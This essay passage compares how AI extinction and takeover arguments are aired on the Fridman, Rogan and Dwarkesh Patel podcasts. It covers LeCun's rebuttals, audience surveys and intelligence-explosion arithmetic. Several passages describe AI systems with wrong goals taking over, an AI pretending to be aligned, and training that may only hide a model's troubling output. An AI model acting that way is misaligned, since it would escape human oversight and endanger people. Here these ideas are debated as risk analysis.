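A newcomer to the discussion of *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* made this objection well. The story puts a human among aliens, but AI developers train their systems on human writing, so a better comparison is a very fast human among slower humans. Even an army of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann probably wouldn't kill everyone, because they would see other people as like themselves. The main reply repeated Yudkowsky's point from Bankless that most possible minds are nothing like ours. Another listener asked why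 a prisoner with no limit on its lifespan would be impatient.

Fridman had raised the question of human data himself near the end of the interview, and it was his strongest challenge. Yudkowsky had called the models' training text a mere shadow of humanity, and Fridman suggested that the shadow might contain something deeply human. Yudkowsky answered that the text would give an alien a good idea of what people are like inside, but that learning to predict it doesn't turn the predictor into a person. That is true, but it leaves open how human such a system would be, which was also Pope's objection.

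Fridman didn't get a clear answer to the more basic question of why a machine with a harmless goal would end up fighting anyone. One listener thought the interview hadn't explained this well enough for newcomers, who would assume that an AI had to turn hostile first.

Yudkowsky also admitted a mistake. He told Fridman that GPT-4 was perhaps just barely a general intelligence, and that he had expected getting there to take further discoveries, not just more computing power added to much the same design. He feared that GPT-5 might be more clearly general and that it would be harder to turn back once companies built it into the economy. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and businesses have come to depend on models like it, so that worry has held up better than his earlier expectations.

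Tegmark's interview followed two weeks later, on 13 April. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which had just published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He mainly argued that the companies were caught in a race that none of them could quit on its own. He called it a suicide race because everyone loses if anyone's AI gets out of control. He hoped public pressure would let executives slow down together. He also said developers had already ignored some obvious precautions, such as not teaching AI to write code and not connecting it to the internet.

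Fridman is as gentle with people who want to stop the AI companies as with the people who run them. He asked Max Tegmark what a six-month pause could achieve and whether it was realistic, but he might have pushed further on how anyone would check that companies and governments were complying. The two are friends, and in a 2021 episode Fridman had already called Tegmark one of the most passionate and brilliant people he knew.

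### Why LeCun thinks AI won't take over

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when Fridman interviewed him for the third time, in March 2024. He was well known for mocking people who expect AI to kill everyone. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he saw a much bigger danger in a few companies controlling the AI systems through which people get their information. To prevent this, he wanted developers to open-source their models so that anyone could adapt them. Fridman agreed, and opened the episode with LeCun's warning about corporate control.

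LeCun's first argument against an AI takeover is that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can't become intelligent enough to be a threat. He said they lacked four essentials, or had them only in a primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.

LeCun supported the point about the physical world with arithmetic. A large model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, around fifty times as much as the text. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world, before they can read or even talk.

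Fridman objected that language is compressed, so each byte of it may contain much more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun later agreed, but said compression also makes language harder for models to learn from. They learn by predicting missing pieces, which works best when the data repeats itself, and compressed data repeats itself less. Fridman also argued that if he knocked over a cup, LeCun might tease him about it, and a model could learn from enough jokes like that that cups fall and break. LeCun thought that most of what babies learn is never written down.

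Fridman asked his hardest question about fifty minutes in. He said that if he had applied LeCun's reasoning a few years earlier, he would never have predicted that language models would work so well. LeCun gave a long answer about the success of self-supervised learning, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of its data. He admitted that the gains from making models larger had surprised him, but he didn't say why his reasoning had missed them. Fridman teased him for using so many words and asked again. LeCun then said of language models that people are "fooled by their fluency".

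Much of what LeCun said about reasoning and planning is now out of date. One of his arguments was that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, or piece of a word, however hard the question is, whereas a person spends longer on harder problems. But he also said that the total grows with the number of tokens, which means a model can spend more computation on a problem by writing more. Six months later OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out long working before it answers, and writes more of it for harder problems. LeCun had expected systems that could plan their answers to be designed extremely differently from existing language models. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so neither model could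 have retrieved the solutions from its training data.

LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer permanently wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and a 10,000-token answer has about a one in 22,000 chance. He acknowledged that this assumes errors are independent, which he called a very strong assumption. Fridman asked whether the truth might pull a model back towards a correct answer. It can to an extent, since current models often correct their own mistakes and coding agents run tests to find the ones they missed.

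Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about LeCun's other examples. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table in one go. Both examples concern how quickly a machine can learn to act in the physical world, which Olympiad problems don't test. LeCun still works on this problem. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is named after the term he told Fridman he preferred to AGI.

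The second part of LeCun's case is about the more capable systems he thought would replace language models. Fridman introduced it by asking him to explain the doomers' perspective and why they were wrong. LeCun chose a version of their argument that was easy to answer, in which somebody discovers the secret of superintelligence, turns on a machine and loses control of it the same day. He replied that progress would be gradual, with machines as smart as a cat or a parrot first, and that developers would improve the safeguards along the way. That is a reasonable reply to a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who told Bankless that people would probably put AI everywhere before it turned on them.

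LeCun next said that AI wouldn't want to dominate anyone. He argued that humans, chimpanzees and wolves want to dominate because they are social animals, whereas orangutans, which live alone and are almost as smart as people, don't. Developers would have to build that desire into a machine, he said, and they have every reason to build obedient machines instead. Fridman summed this up approvingly. Yet the extinction argument requires only a machine that has a goal and can see that people might get in the way, whether or not it enjoys power. Fridman had already interviewed both Yudkowsky and Tegmark, so he could have raised this objection.

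LeCun then described how he would keep future systems under control. Their designers would give them an objective that included rules such as obeying humans unless this would hurt other humans. Fridman joked that he'd heard that somewhere before, meaning Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which such rules keep going wrong. He asked about unintended consequences. LeCun accepted that the rules would sometimes fail and said engineers would correct them, just as they had spent decades making jet engines reliable without a separate group for safety.

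The jet engine is a poor example for LeCun's purpose. Aviation regulators have to certify each new engine design, and investigators study every serious failure. Engineers could learn from crashes because they survived them. Yudkowsky's main objection is that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it. Fridman didn't raise this objection with LeCun.

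Fridman did better on misuse. He imagined an AI persuasive enough to control people's minds and asked whether governments might use it as a weapon, like a nuclear bomb. LeCun said that everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart, which would filter out propaganda the way email filters block spam. Fridman answered that with nuclear weapons it had mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun didn't expect anyone to get far ahead, because AI ideas spread quickly. He said that other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. This was a proper exchange, with two follow-ups. But neither of them raised the possibility that the assistant itself could have the wrong goals, which would leave nothing to filter what it told people.

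Fridman also did not correct a factual error. LeCun said that nobody, not even a country, had used biological weapons, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War, when its forces spread plague in several cities. LeCun's claim that language models give no more help with such weapons than a search engine has become less plausible. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that its new model would give meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. LeCun's point that laboratory work is much harder than reading instructions is still a good one.

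LeCun's most important concession about safety came when he told Fridman that "they're right" about critics who complain that nobody can control language models. This didn't worry him because he expected a different and more controllable kind of AI to replace them before machines became truly intelligent. So far that hasn't happened, and the most capable systems of late 2026 are descendants of the models he was talking about. If they keep improving, LeCun's argument gives no reason to think they will be safe. Fridman spent an hour questioning LeCun's view of the limits of language models but never asked what it would mean for safety if that view was wrong.

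### Is he too gentle?

Critics have accused Fridman of going easy on powerful guests since at least 2023, when Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called him "a softball interviewer". An encyclopedia entry, *Lex Fridman*, also cites a Haaretz article by Ben Samuel, which argued that Fridman had failed to challenge claims by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. CJR's *The Idiot* (2025) calls his style compelling but "anti-journalistic". PJ Media's *Critiquing the Commentators* (2024) gave him a C and faulted the show for depending entirely on the guest, arguing that fascinating guests make excellent episodes but Fridman can't make up for a dull guest.

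In a post that Conversational Leadership quotes, Fridman wrote that he preferred to explore different perspectives calmly, although people online wanted him to "pick a side" and be outraged. MIT professor Manolis Kellis defends him as a good listener in another copy of the entry, *Lex Fridman*. In *Lex the T-Rex*, one fan, El Jeff-E (2024), agreed that Fridman could push back more but thought it was the audience's job to judge the guests.

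His defenders also say that guests open up when they don't feel under attack. CJR opens with an example from November 2023, when Fridman asked Elon Musk about his inner life. Musk paused, said "My mind is a storm", and added that most people wouldn't want to be him. An aggressive interviewer probably wouldn't have got that answer. It tells listeners about Musk's state of mind, but they need other information to judge whether his AI company is safe.

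The AI interviews offer better support for the defenders. Altman made useful remarks about the chance of extinction and about his own board in answer to friendly questions. But leaving the judgement to the audience only works if the audience knows enough to judge. Few listeners could have known that Japan had used biological weapons, or that LeCun's point about orangutans missed the main argument, so it was up to the host to make those corrections.

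Fridman can be both warm and persistent. When LeCun avoided his question about the success of language models, Fridman joked about it and asked again, and LeCun stayed cheerful for the rest of the interview. Fridman could have done the same with Altman after Altman said there was some chance of everyone dying.

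## What does Joe Rogan's audience hear about AI danger?

Joe Rogan has a much bigger audience than Fridman and no technical training. He started his show in 2009, and The Week (2024) describes a typical episode as hours of rambling, friendly talk with one guest, sometimes with whiskey or marijuana. He brings up AI with physicists, film-makers and comedians as well as the people who build it, so his regular listeners hear about it more often than his list of AI guests suggests. Rogan tends to agree with his guests. He has agreed with some who fear a catastrophe and others who think the idea is silly, sometimes only months apart.

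### Who listens

Most of Rogan's listeners are young men. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta et al., 2026) used records of what a panel of Americans watched on YouTube and played on Spotify between January 2023 and October 2025. Men accounted for 83.4% of the time spent on Rogan's content, and the median age was 35. Among people aged 28 or under, the male share was 88.5%. Rogan's online audience among young men was almost five times that of Fox News.

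In a survey described by PsyPost, nearly 10% of respondents listened at least occasionally, and more than 70% of those listeners were men, a slightly lower share than in the tracking data. The two results are compatible because the survey counted people while the tracking data counted hours, and women who listen may listen for fewer hours than men.

People often call Rogan's audience politically mixed. The best support for this is EMARKETER's *Joe Rogan dominates Spotify's 2024 podcast rankings*, which lists 35% of listeners as independents, 32% as Republicans and 27% as Democrats. An earlier poll, Morning Consult's *Few Politicians Have Appeared on Joe Rogan's Podcast* (2022), found that his fans leaned heavily Republican, but that almost half of them hadn't voted for Donald Trump in 2020.

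In March 2025, Pew asked 9,482 adults about 30 news sources (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025, *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*). Among Republicans, 22% regularly got news from Rogan and 31% trusted him for news. His news audience was among the five most right-leaning of the 30, further right than that of Fox News.

Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Pew assigns independents to the party they lean towards, and most lean one way. Leaving them in a separate group, as the 2024 figures do, makes almost any audience look more balanced. Pew also counted only people who said they got news from Rogan, which excludes those who listen for the comedy or the fighting. The audience as a whole therefore leans right but includes a large minority of Democrats, while the people who get news from Rogan lean right much more strongly.

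Distrust may describe these listeners better than party does. *Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity* (2025), which draws on national samples of 2,907 people in October 2022 and 1,000 in November 2023, concludes that Rogan's listeners cross the usual party lines and share a suspicion of institutions and experts and a taste for conspiracy theories. Pew similarly found that Rogan's show is one of six news sources that do better among people who distrust the national media, while most do better among people who trust it (Liedke and Shearer, 2025, *Many Americans who generally distrust national news organizations still express trust*). That pattern comes mainly from Republicans. Democrats who distrust the national media have no particular favourites.

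Rogan's listeners also have less faith in politics than Republicans overall. Miljanich and Lall's *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy* reports that 37% of them called voting a very effective way to influence government in 2025 Gallup data, compared with 51% of all Republicans. The comparison covers only people who named a podcaster or influencer among their top news sources, about 1,000 of more than 20,000 respondents, so it describes Rogan's most devoted followers.

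Rogan's listeners tend to distrust institutions, so they need little persuading from safety researchers that technology companies are reckless. They are less likely to believe that a government agency or an international treaty could do anything about it, and most proposals for preventing a catastrophe depend on one or the other.

### Guests from 2023 to 2025

Rogan's first two big AI interviews after ChatGPT were with people who wanted the technology to go ahead. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, appeared on the show in July 2023. A month earlier, he had argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that an AI has no urge to kill anyone because evolution never shaped it to fight for survival. LeCun made much the same argument to Fridman the following year, with the same weakness.

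Altman followed in October 2023, five months after he signed the statement on extinction. He and Rogan talked about whether AI could govern more fairly than politicians, and about people merging with machines. Rogan has returned to both ideas many times since.

The warnings began in December 2023 with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its criticism of social media. Deciphr AI's episode summary, *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, shows how they built their case on that earlier work. They talked about infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so the page never ends. It was meant to be convenient, but once companies were competing for attention, it helped keep people hooked. Harris and Raskin feared that competition would do the same to AI, whose makers were already finding abilities in their systems that they hadn't planned. They wanted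 countries to coordinate urgently. They were also excited about some uses of AI, such as decoding animal communication.

This argument is easier to follow than Yudkowsky's. Listeners have to believe that companies in a race will cut corners, which most of Rogan's audience already believed, but they don't have to picture an alien mind. However, the argument leaves out why AI might be worse than social media. An app that makes people miserable can still be regulated ten years later, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might prevent people from regulating it.

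In May 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who aren't related to Tristan Harris, gave the most alarming interview of the period. Their company, Gladstone AI, had just warned in a report for the US State Department that advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction. Their story about "rant mode" spread further than anything else in the interview. They said that a chatbot told to repeat one word over and over would eventually start writing about its own suffering, and that engineers at one lab had a target for reducing such output.

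The story is poor evidence that chatbots suffer. Other researchers had shown the previous autumn that the same trick makes a model stray from its task and output pieces of its training data, which includes plenty of science fiction about unhappy machines. The story is better evidence for the third step of the extinction argument. If a company trains a model until it stops saying something disturbing, outsiders can't tell whether the training removed the cause or only stopped the model from saying it.

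The brothers returned in April 2025, and Rogan began by asking what time it was on the doomsday clock for AI. By then they were focusing on national security, especially how easily Chinese spies could steal from American labs. Fear of China is a reason to guard the labs better, and it is also the usual American argument against slowing down.

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who was running his own AI company, xAI, told Rogan that there was about a 20% chance of annihilation and an 80% chance that things would go well, and he presented these odds as good news. On Rogan's show he has also linked the danger to politics, arguing that an AI trained to put progressive values above everything else might do something monstrous to satisfy them. This is a partisan version of the researchers' point about wrong goals.

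The quickest reversal in what Rogan's audience heard about AI came in July 2025. According to the summary in Speak AI's *#2344*, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, said that AI could empower or distract people depending on how they used it, and that human creativity and consciousness were irreplaceable. The next episode's guest was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity.

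### Jensen Huang's reassurance

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the fullest case for calm in December 2025. He told Rogan that AI becomes safer as it becomes more powerful, because developers use much of the extra computing power to make its answers more accurate. He called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*), and at another point said a doomsday was never going to happen (TweakTown, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*). He also dismissed the idea that AI would replace humans as the dominant species.

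Huang is right that a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, which makes it safer for a doctor or programmer to use. But greater accuracy would make a system with the wrong goals more dangerous. Huang doesn't address goals in his argument, whereas LeCun at least proposed a way to give future machines good ones.

Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025), a headline about the same interview, quotes Huang as saying that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame. According to TechSpot, Rogan had asked whether beating China in the AI race could be critical to national security, and Huang replied that nobody knew how AI would affect people's lives or the balance of power. Without that context, the headline seems to contradict his confidence about doomsday. Huang then compared the race to the Manhattan Project, an odd comparison for someone calming people's fears, because the project's scientists built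 a weapon that could destroy cities.

Huang also had a lot of money at stake in AI's growth. His view hardened afterwards. In a July interview, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the prospect of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" and urged Washington not to base policy on science fiction.

### What Rogan said in 2026

Andreessen returned to the show in May 2026. According to his firm's description of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he argued that AI adds to people's thinking more than it replaces them and that its long-term effects will be overwhelmingly positive. The description acknowledges growing public fear of automation and surveillance. It mentions coding tools, medicine and education, but not losing control of AI.

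By then Rogan was talking about AI with almost every guest. Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Keeps Sharing Contradictory Takes On AI* describes an episode with Bob Lazar, who claims to have worked on alien spacecraft, in which Rogan took three incompatible positions within minutes. He started by saying that engineers working on Claude thought it might already be sentient. He also talked with the film-maker Roger Avary about an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic to study poetry. Rogan was bemused that anyone would leave such a job at such a time, according to Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan Laughs Off The AI Executive That Quit*. More importantly, the engineer had been working on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

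In July Rogan worried that a small group of people could end up controlling a "digital god". But in September he told the physicist Carlo Rovelli that he had a "crazy hope" that humans would eventually hand government over to AI, including foreign relations, and that this might end war. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, reports that Rogan said the idea would terrify people, pointed to how badly humans had done so far, and then conceded that an AI takeover of the world would be horrifying.

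By the end of the month, Rogan was no longer hopeful. In a conversation with the comedian Sam Morril, he compared AI with *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and said, "I think we're in trouble." He thought people were too relaxed because AI systems were only breaking into websites so far, and he asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. West (2026) quotes the exchange in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*.

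Rogan was partly repeating what was in the news. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just quit and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. West also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, a National Public Radio story (Brumfiel, 2026), described fears of extinction as surging in the week before 15 September.

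These swings are understandable, because plenty of well-informed people also think AI might turn out wonderfully or terribly. Musk put numbers on the same uncertainty with his 20% and 80%. Rogan's problem is that he rarely asks a guest to respond to an earlier guest's claims, which the Bankless hosts did with Hanson. He could have asked Huang what he thought of the Harris brothers' report, or asked Andreessen why so many people who work at AI companies are frightened.

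### Elites, surveillance and the electronic butterfly

Rogan's ideas about AI long predate ChatGPT, and they differ from the researchers' argument in ways that affect what his listeners learn.

The most important theme is Rogan's distrust of powerful people. When he talks about a small group with a digital god, he is asking who will own the technology. That's a serious question, and some safety researchers study it, but it assumes that the owners will be in control. According to the extinction argument, nobody will be, so replacing greedy owners with decent ones wouldn't help unless the decent ones had also solved alignment. A listener who takes in only Rogan's version might conclude that everyone should be given a powerful AI, as LeCun and Andreessen would like, but that would add to the danger if the systems themselves can't be trusted.

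The second of these ideas is surveillance, as in *1984*. Governments and companies can already use AI to watch people and don't need superintelligence to do it, so the fear is well founded. But this fear also makes AI danger look like more of a familiar problem that people have lived with for years and mostly survived.

Rogan has also told guests for years that humans are a kind of caterpillar, building a cocoon without knowing why, and that an electronic butterfly will come out of it. In this theory of evolution, people's appetite for new gadgets is how nature produces its next form of life. Hanson also expects artificial descendants with strange values, but he argues from economics and history. Rogan's version is closer to a myth, and it encourages people to watch rather than act, because if AI replaces humans the way butterflies replace caterpillars, nobody is to blame and there is nothing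 to stop. The researchers who went on his show think that particular companies are making decisions that they could make differently.

The films he cites, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, are misleading in a smaller way. Their machines are at war with humanity, but the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on hostility. His remark about websites and the power grid is much closer to what researchers say, because he starts from something AI systems can do now and considers what could happen as they improve.

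Of Rogan's views, his hope for an AI government is the least consistent with the others. An AI that ran foreign policy would end wars in a way people liked only if someone had first solved alignment. Voluntarily handing power to an AI is also quite similar to the route to catastrophe that Christiano thought most likely. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants people to keep more control over AI, raised an objection that would apply even if the AI worked perfectly. She said that AI has no conscience and isn't accountable to Americans, so decisions about war must stay with humans.

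### Did Rogan carry AI risk across party lines?

Rogan's warnings about AI may have reached listeners who would have ignored them from a professor or a newspaper. He endorsed Trump in 2024, and Trump wants to speed up AI development to compete with China. Rogan's right-leaning listeners, most of whom voted for Trump, have therefore heard someone they trust contradict the president.

The clearest example is from June 2025, when Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Rogan spent about twelve minutes on AI safety near the start of an episode and was appalled by the proposal. He didn't connect it with investors like Andreessen, who had complained at length on the show after Trump's election about the Biden administration's plans to regulate AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Rogan may have helped a little, but Republican governors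 and many state attorneys general had been fighting the ban for their own reasons, and there is no evidence that he changed a senator's vote.

Ash and colleagues provide the best evidence that Rogan can influence his audience at all. Rogan commentates for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), and when it holds an event in a county, young men there spend more time on his show for some months. They compared young men's primary voting after these events with that of older men and young women. In 2016 and 2020, when Rogan favoured the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the events moved young men about 1.5 percentage points towards the Democratic primary. In 2024, when he favoured Trump, they moved young men about 2.5 points towards the Republican one. Trump is close to the UFC, so the events might have helped him without Rogan, but that wouldn't explain the earlier shift towards Sanders.

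This finding makes it more believable that Rogan could change minds about AI, but its details count against that. The effect appeared only in primaries where Sanders or Trump was running. Young men followed Rogan to a candidate he liked, but there is no sign that they adopted a broader outlook from him. He doesn't back one side on AI, and he gives his listeners reasons for both hope and fear in the same month. The study didn't measure anyone's opinion of AI, and no published survey has compared Rogan's listeners before and after one of his AI episodes.

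Politics is also a small part of what they hear. Ash and colleagues used a language model to label 466,328 overlapping passages from his transcripts. Only 8.5% had a political slant, compared with a third to two-thirds on cable news programmes. The labels showed Rogan moving from left-wing to right-wing populism after 2020, while Good Authority, which scored the ideology of individual statements, found that his 2024 episodes leaned slightly liberal on average. A host whose politics are this hard to classify may be well placed to keep a subject from becoming partisan. That is different from spreading concern about AI across party lines, and conservatives had other sources of worry by 2026. Kremer, a longtime conservative activist, was criticising Rogan for being too willing to trust AI.

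Rogan may now talk less about the politics of AI. On 1 December 2026 he told the comedian Bobby Lee that he no longer wanted to host politicians or discuss politics, which he called "a dirty business". Inquisitr's *Joe Rogan says he no longer wants politicians on his podcast* (2026) notes that he left room for "a few good people". He had already fallen out with Trump over the war in Iran, mass deportations and the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files, and Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress.

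If he keeps to this, lab leaders, investors and safety researchers can still come on, because none of them holds office. Andreessen could complain about regulation again, while a senator who had written an AI bill would find it harder to get invited to defend it. Rogan has interviewed JD Vance, the vice president, and James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas in November. Few other shows would let a politician present an AI law to so many people who distrust the news.

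## What do Dwarkesh Patel's technical interviews add?

Dwarkesh Patel routinely asks one guest to respond to another's arguments, which Rogan rarely does, though Rogan's audience is far larger. Patel can do this because he has usually read what both guests wrote. He has also spent more time than the other hosts on how fast AI would improve once it was doing AI research itself.

Patel reads for days before an interview. He has written that he noticed a gap in his understanding only after days of this reading, and he called it "kind of tragic" how much he had forgotten from earlier interviews. He now makes flashcards, and a program quizzes him on them for years. Every, a technology publication, reports that he also loads books and academic papers from a guest's field into Claude, asks it questions about them, and has it write flashcards on the points he must not miss.

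Patel's guests have to defend the steps of their argument as well as the conclusion. In April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* to launch AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Patel asked why language models, which have read nearly everything, haven't made a single discovery by connecting two known facts, as a person once did with magnesium and migraines. Alexander replied that humans can't do it either, since hardly anyone notices that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root.

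Patel had a counterexample ready in the scholar David Anthony, who noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse", and inferred that the languages had a common source within the last 6,000 years. Genetic evidence supported him about a decade later. Alexander then had to explain how Anthony's case differed, and said the discovery took years of good hunches as well as a full memory. Kokotajlo gave a better answer, saying that nothing in the models' training had pushed them to make such connections. A host who didn't know Anthony's work would probably have stopped at the first reply.

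The drawback of this technical depth is jargon. Patel once suggested to Yudkowsky that training would favour a system that really is nice over one that pretends to be, because pretending needs a more complicated network. The argument is interesting, but he made it in terms of regularisation and stochastic gradient descent without explaining either.

### Four hours with Yudkowsky

That exchange comes from an interview of just over four hours, released on 6 April 2023, a week after Fridman's. Towards the end, Patel listed his reasons for putting the chance of doom below 50%. He thought any one of them, if true, would make doom much less likely.

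Patel at first distrusted abstract arguments that end in wild conclusions, since a theologian could argue in the same way that the Rapture is coming. Yudkowsky asked whether he accepted that, in the long run, intelligent things designing other intelligent things would replace a world shaped by evolution. Patel did, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this was also a wild conclusion, so Patel's scepticism ruled out something he believed himself. Patel called this a really good point and kept only his doubts about how and when it would happen.

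Patel next suggested that alignment might be easier than people feared, because so few had worked on it and because models start from human writing. Yudkowsky described a way it could work. Developers would train a model to recognise kind people and valid arguments, filter its training data accordingly, and hope that the model became good rather than just imitating goodness. He had imagined something similar in 2003. Patel found this compelling and asked why Yudkowsky didn't give it even a 1% chance.

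Yudkowsky answered mostly that the people running the companies wouldn't try it, or wouldn't understand what to aim for. He gave a related plan, an AI that works only on making humans smarter, more than a 10% chance of being technically feasible if people looked in exactly the right direction, but he didn't expect them to. Patel had got him to separate the claim that alignment is nearly impossible from the claim that the people building AI won't do what it requires, which were easy to confuse on Bankless. The distinction still matters to Yudkowsky's position. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he told the researcher Geoffrey Irving in August 2026 that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed.

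Patel's argument about gradual progress has lasted longer. He said that if AI improves step by step, there will be a period when people can keep roughly human-level systems in check and use them to help align the next ones. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be a year like that but asked what anyone would do with it. He also thought alignment was the worst job to give an untrusted AI, because people can't easily check the answer. They didn't settle this. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) presents much the same idea as the main hope now for controlling superintelligence, although Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working.

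Patel did worse when he tried to describe what a friendly AI would want. He gave at least a 10% chance that an AI would absorb human sympathies from human text, and Yudkowsky asked him to name one goal that people's flourishing would serve best. Patel suggested that the AI might keep humans as they keep animals in zoos, then took back the word "zoo". He also said that humans are much cleverer than spruce trees and still want them around. Yudkowsky said Patel was inventing reasons for an AI to be nice, and that it might satisfy the same reasons by making people relive one day over and over. Patel admitted that this was the better argument. It exposed the weakness of his examples without ruling out that human text could produce humanlike motives.

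Patel's objection that held up best was that Yudkowsky's theory predicted the end of the world but no earlier events. He compared Yudkowsky to an economist who says a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years but can't name anything that will happen first. Yudkowsky replied that he was only being honest about his ignorance. He compared optimists about AI to someone who puts the odds of winning a lottery at 50-50 because they'll either win or lose. He thought both misjudge the range of outcomes, since most goals an AI could have leave no room for people.

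Patel answered that developers know what data they train on and what they reward, so the AI's goals aren't random. Yudkowsky agreed that an alien who had watched 10,000 planets build AI could predict where training leads, but said that humans had seen no examples. That is a good reason to be afraid, but not to be nearly certain that the AI's goals will be unsafe, because someone who can't say which goals training tends to produce also can't say that safe ones are rare.

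### The takeoff calculation

Many of Patel's later guests have argued about how much warning people would get. An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with its own podcast, that AI companies plan to automate AI research first so they can go faster.

Suppose AI ability takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6 months, 4.2, 2.94, 2.06 and so on. However many there are, their total time never exceeds 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. If the factor is 1 instead, ability keeps doubling every six months, and if it is above 1, progress slows down.

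| Factor | Time for 5 doublings (32 times the ability) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |

Nothing can keep doubling forever, so physical limits must eventually push the factor up, but an explosion only requires it to stay below 1 for long enough. Ability has no agreed unit, so researchers often use something measurable instead, such as the computing power needed to reach a given score.

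The next doubling needs more research than the last one did, because people find the easy ideas first. The factor is the ratio of those two amounts of research, divided by how many times faster research goes now that the AI is twice as good. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research and research goes twice as fast, the factor is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7. If it needs 2.4 times as much, the factor is 1.2.

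Limited computing power can change the result, because researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas. If AI researchers that are twice as good get only 1.3 times as much done because they have to wait for chips, the first example becomes 1.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.08, and there is no explosion. Tasks that AI can't do have a similar effect. If people still do a fifth of the work at the old speed, the whole process can go at most five times faster.

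In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman gave Patel a historical reason to expect a low factor. Since the early 1970s, research effort on computer chips had grown about 18-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys had grown about a million-fold. Effort doubled roughly four times while results doubled twenty times, so ideas got harder to find much more slowly than chips improved. However, the effort figure comes from research spending, which includes laboratories and equipment, whereas an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would add researchers without adding equipment.

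### Where the guests stand

The forecasts in this table refer to different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Guest | Interview | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carl Shulman | June 2023 | A good chance within about ten years that AI can do AI research |
| Paul Christiano | October 2023 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy |
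| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI around 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander | April 2025 | A scenario with AGI in 2027 and possibly superintelligence in 2028 |
| Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | April 2025 | 2045 or later |
| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | No date; thinks language models are a dead end |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person |
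| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | 90% within ten years, and about even odds within one to three, for "a country of geniuses in a data center" |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One in three for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation in 2040 (median); 10–20% for an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

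Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected millions of automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less, which implies a factor well below 1. AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress that a company makes in one month with AI's help. It puts this multiplier at five for algorithms by about March 2027.

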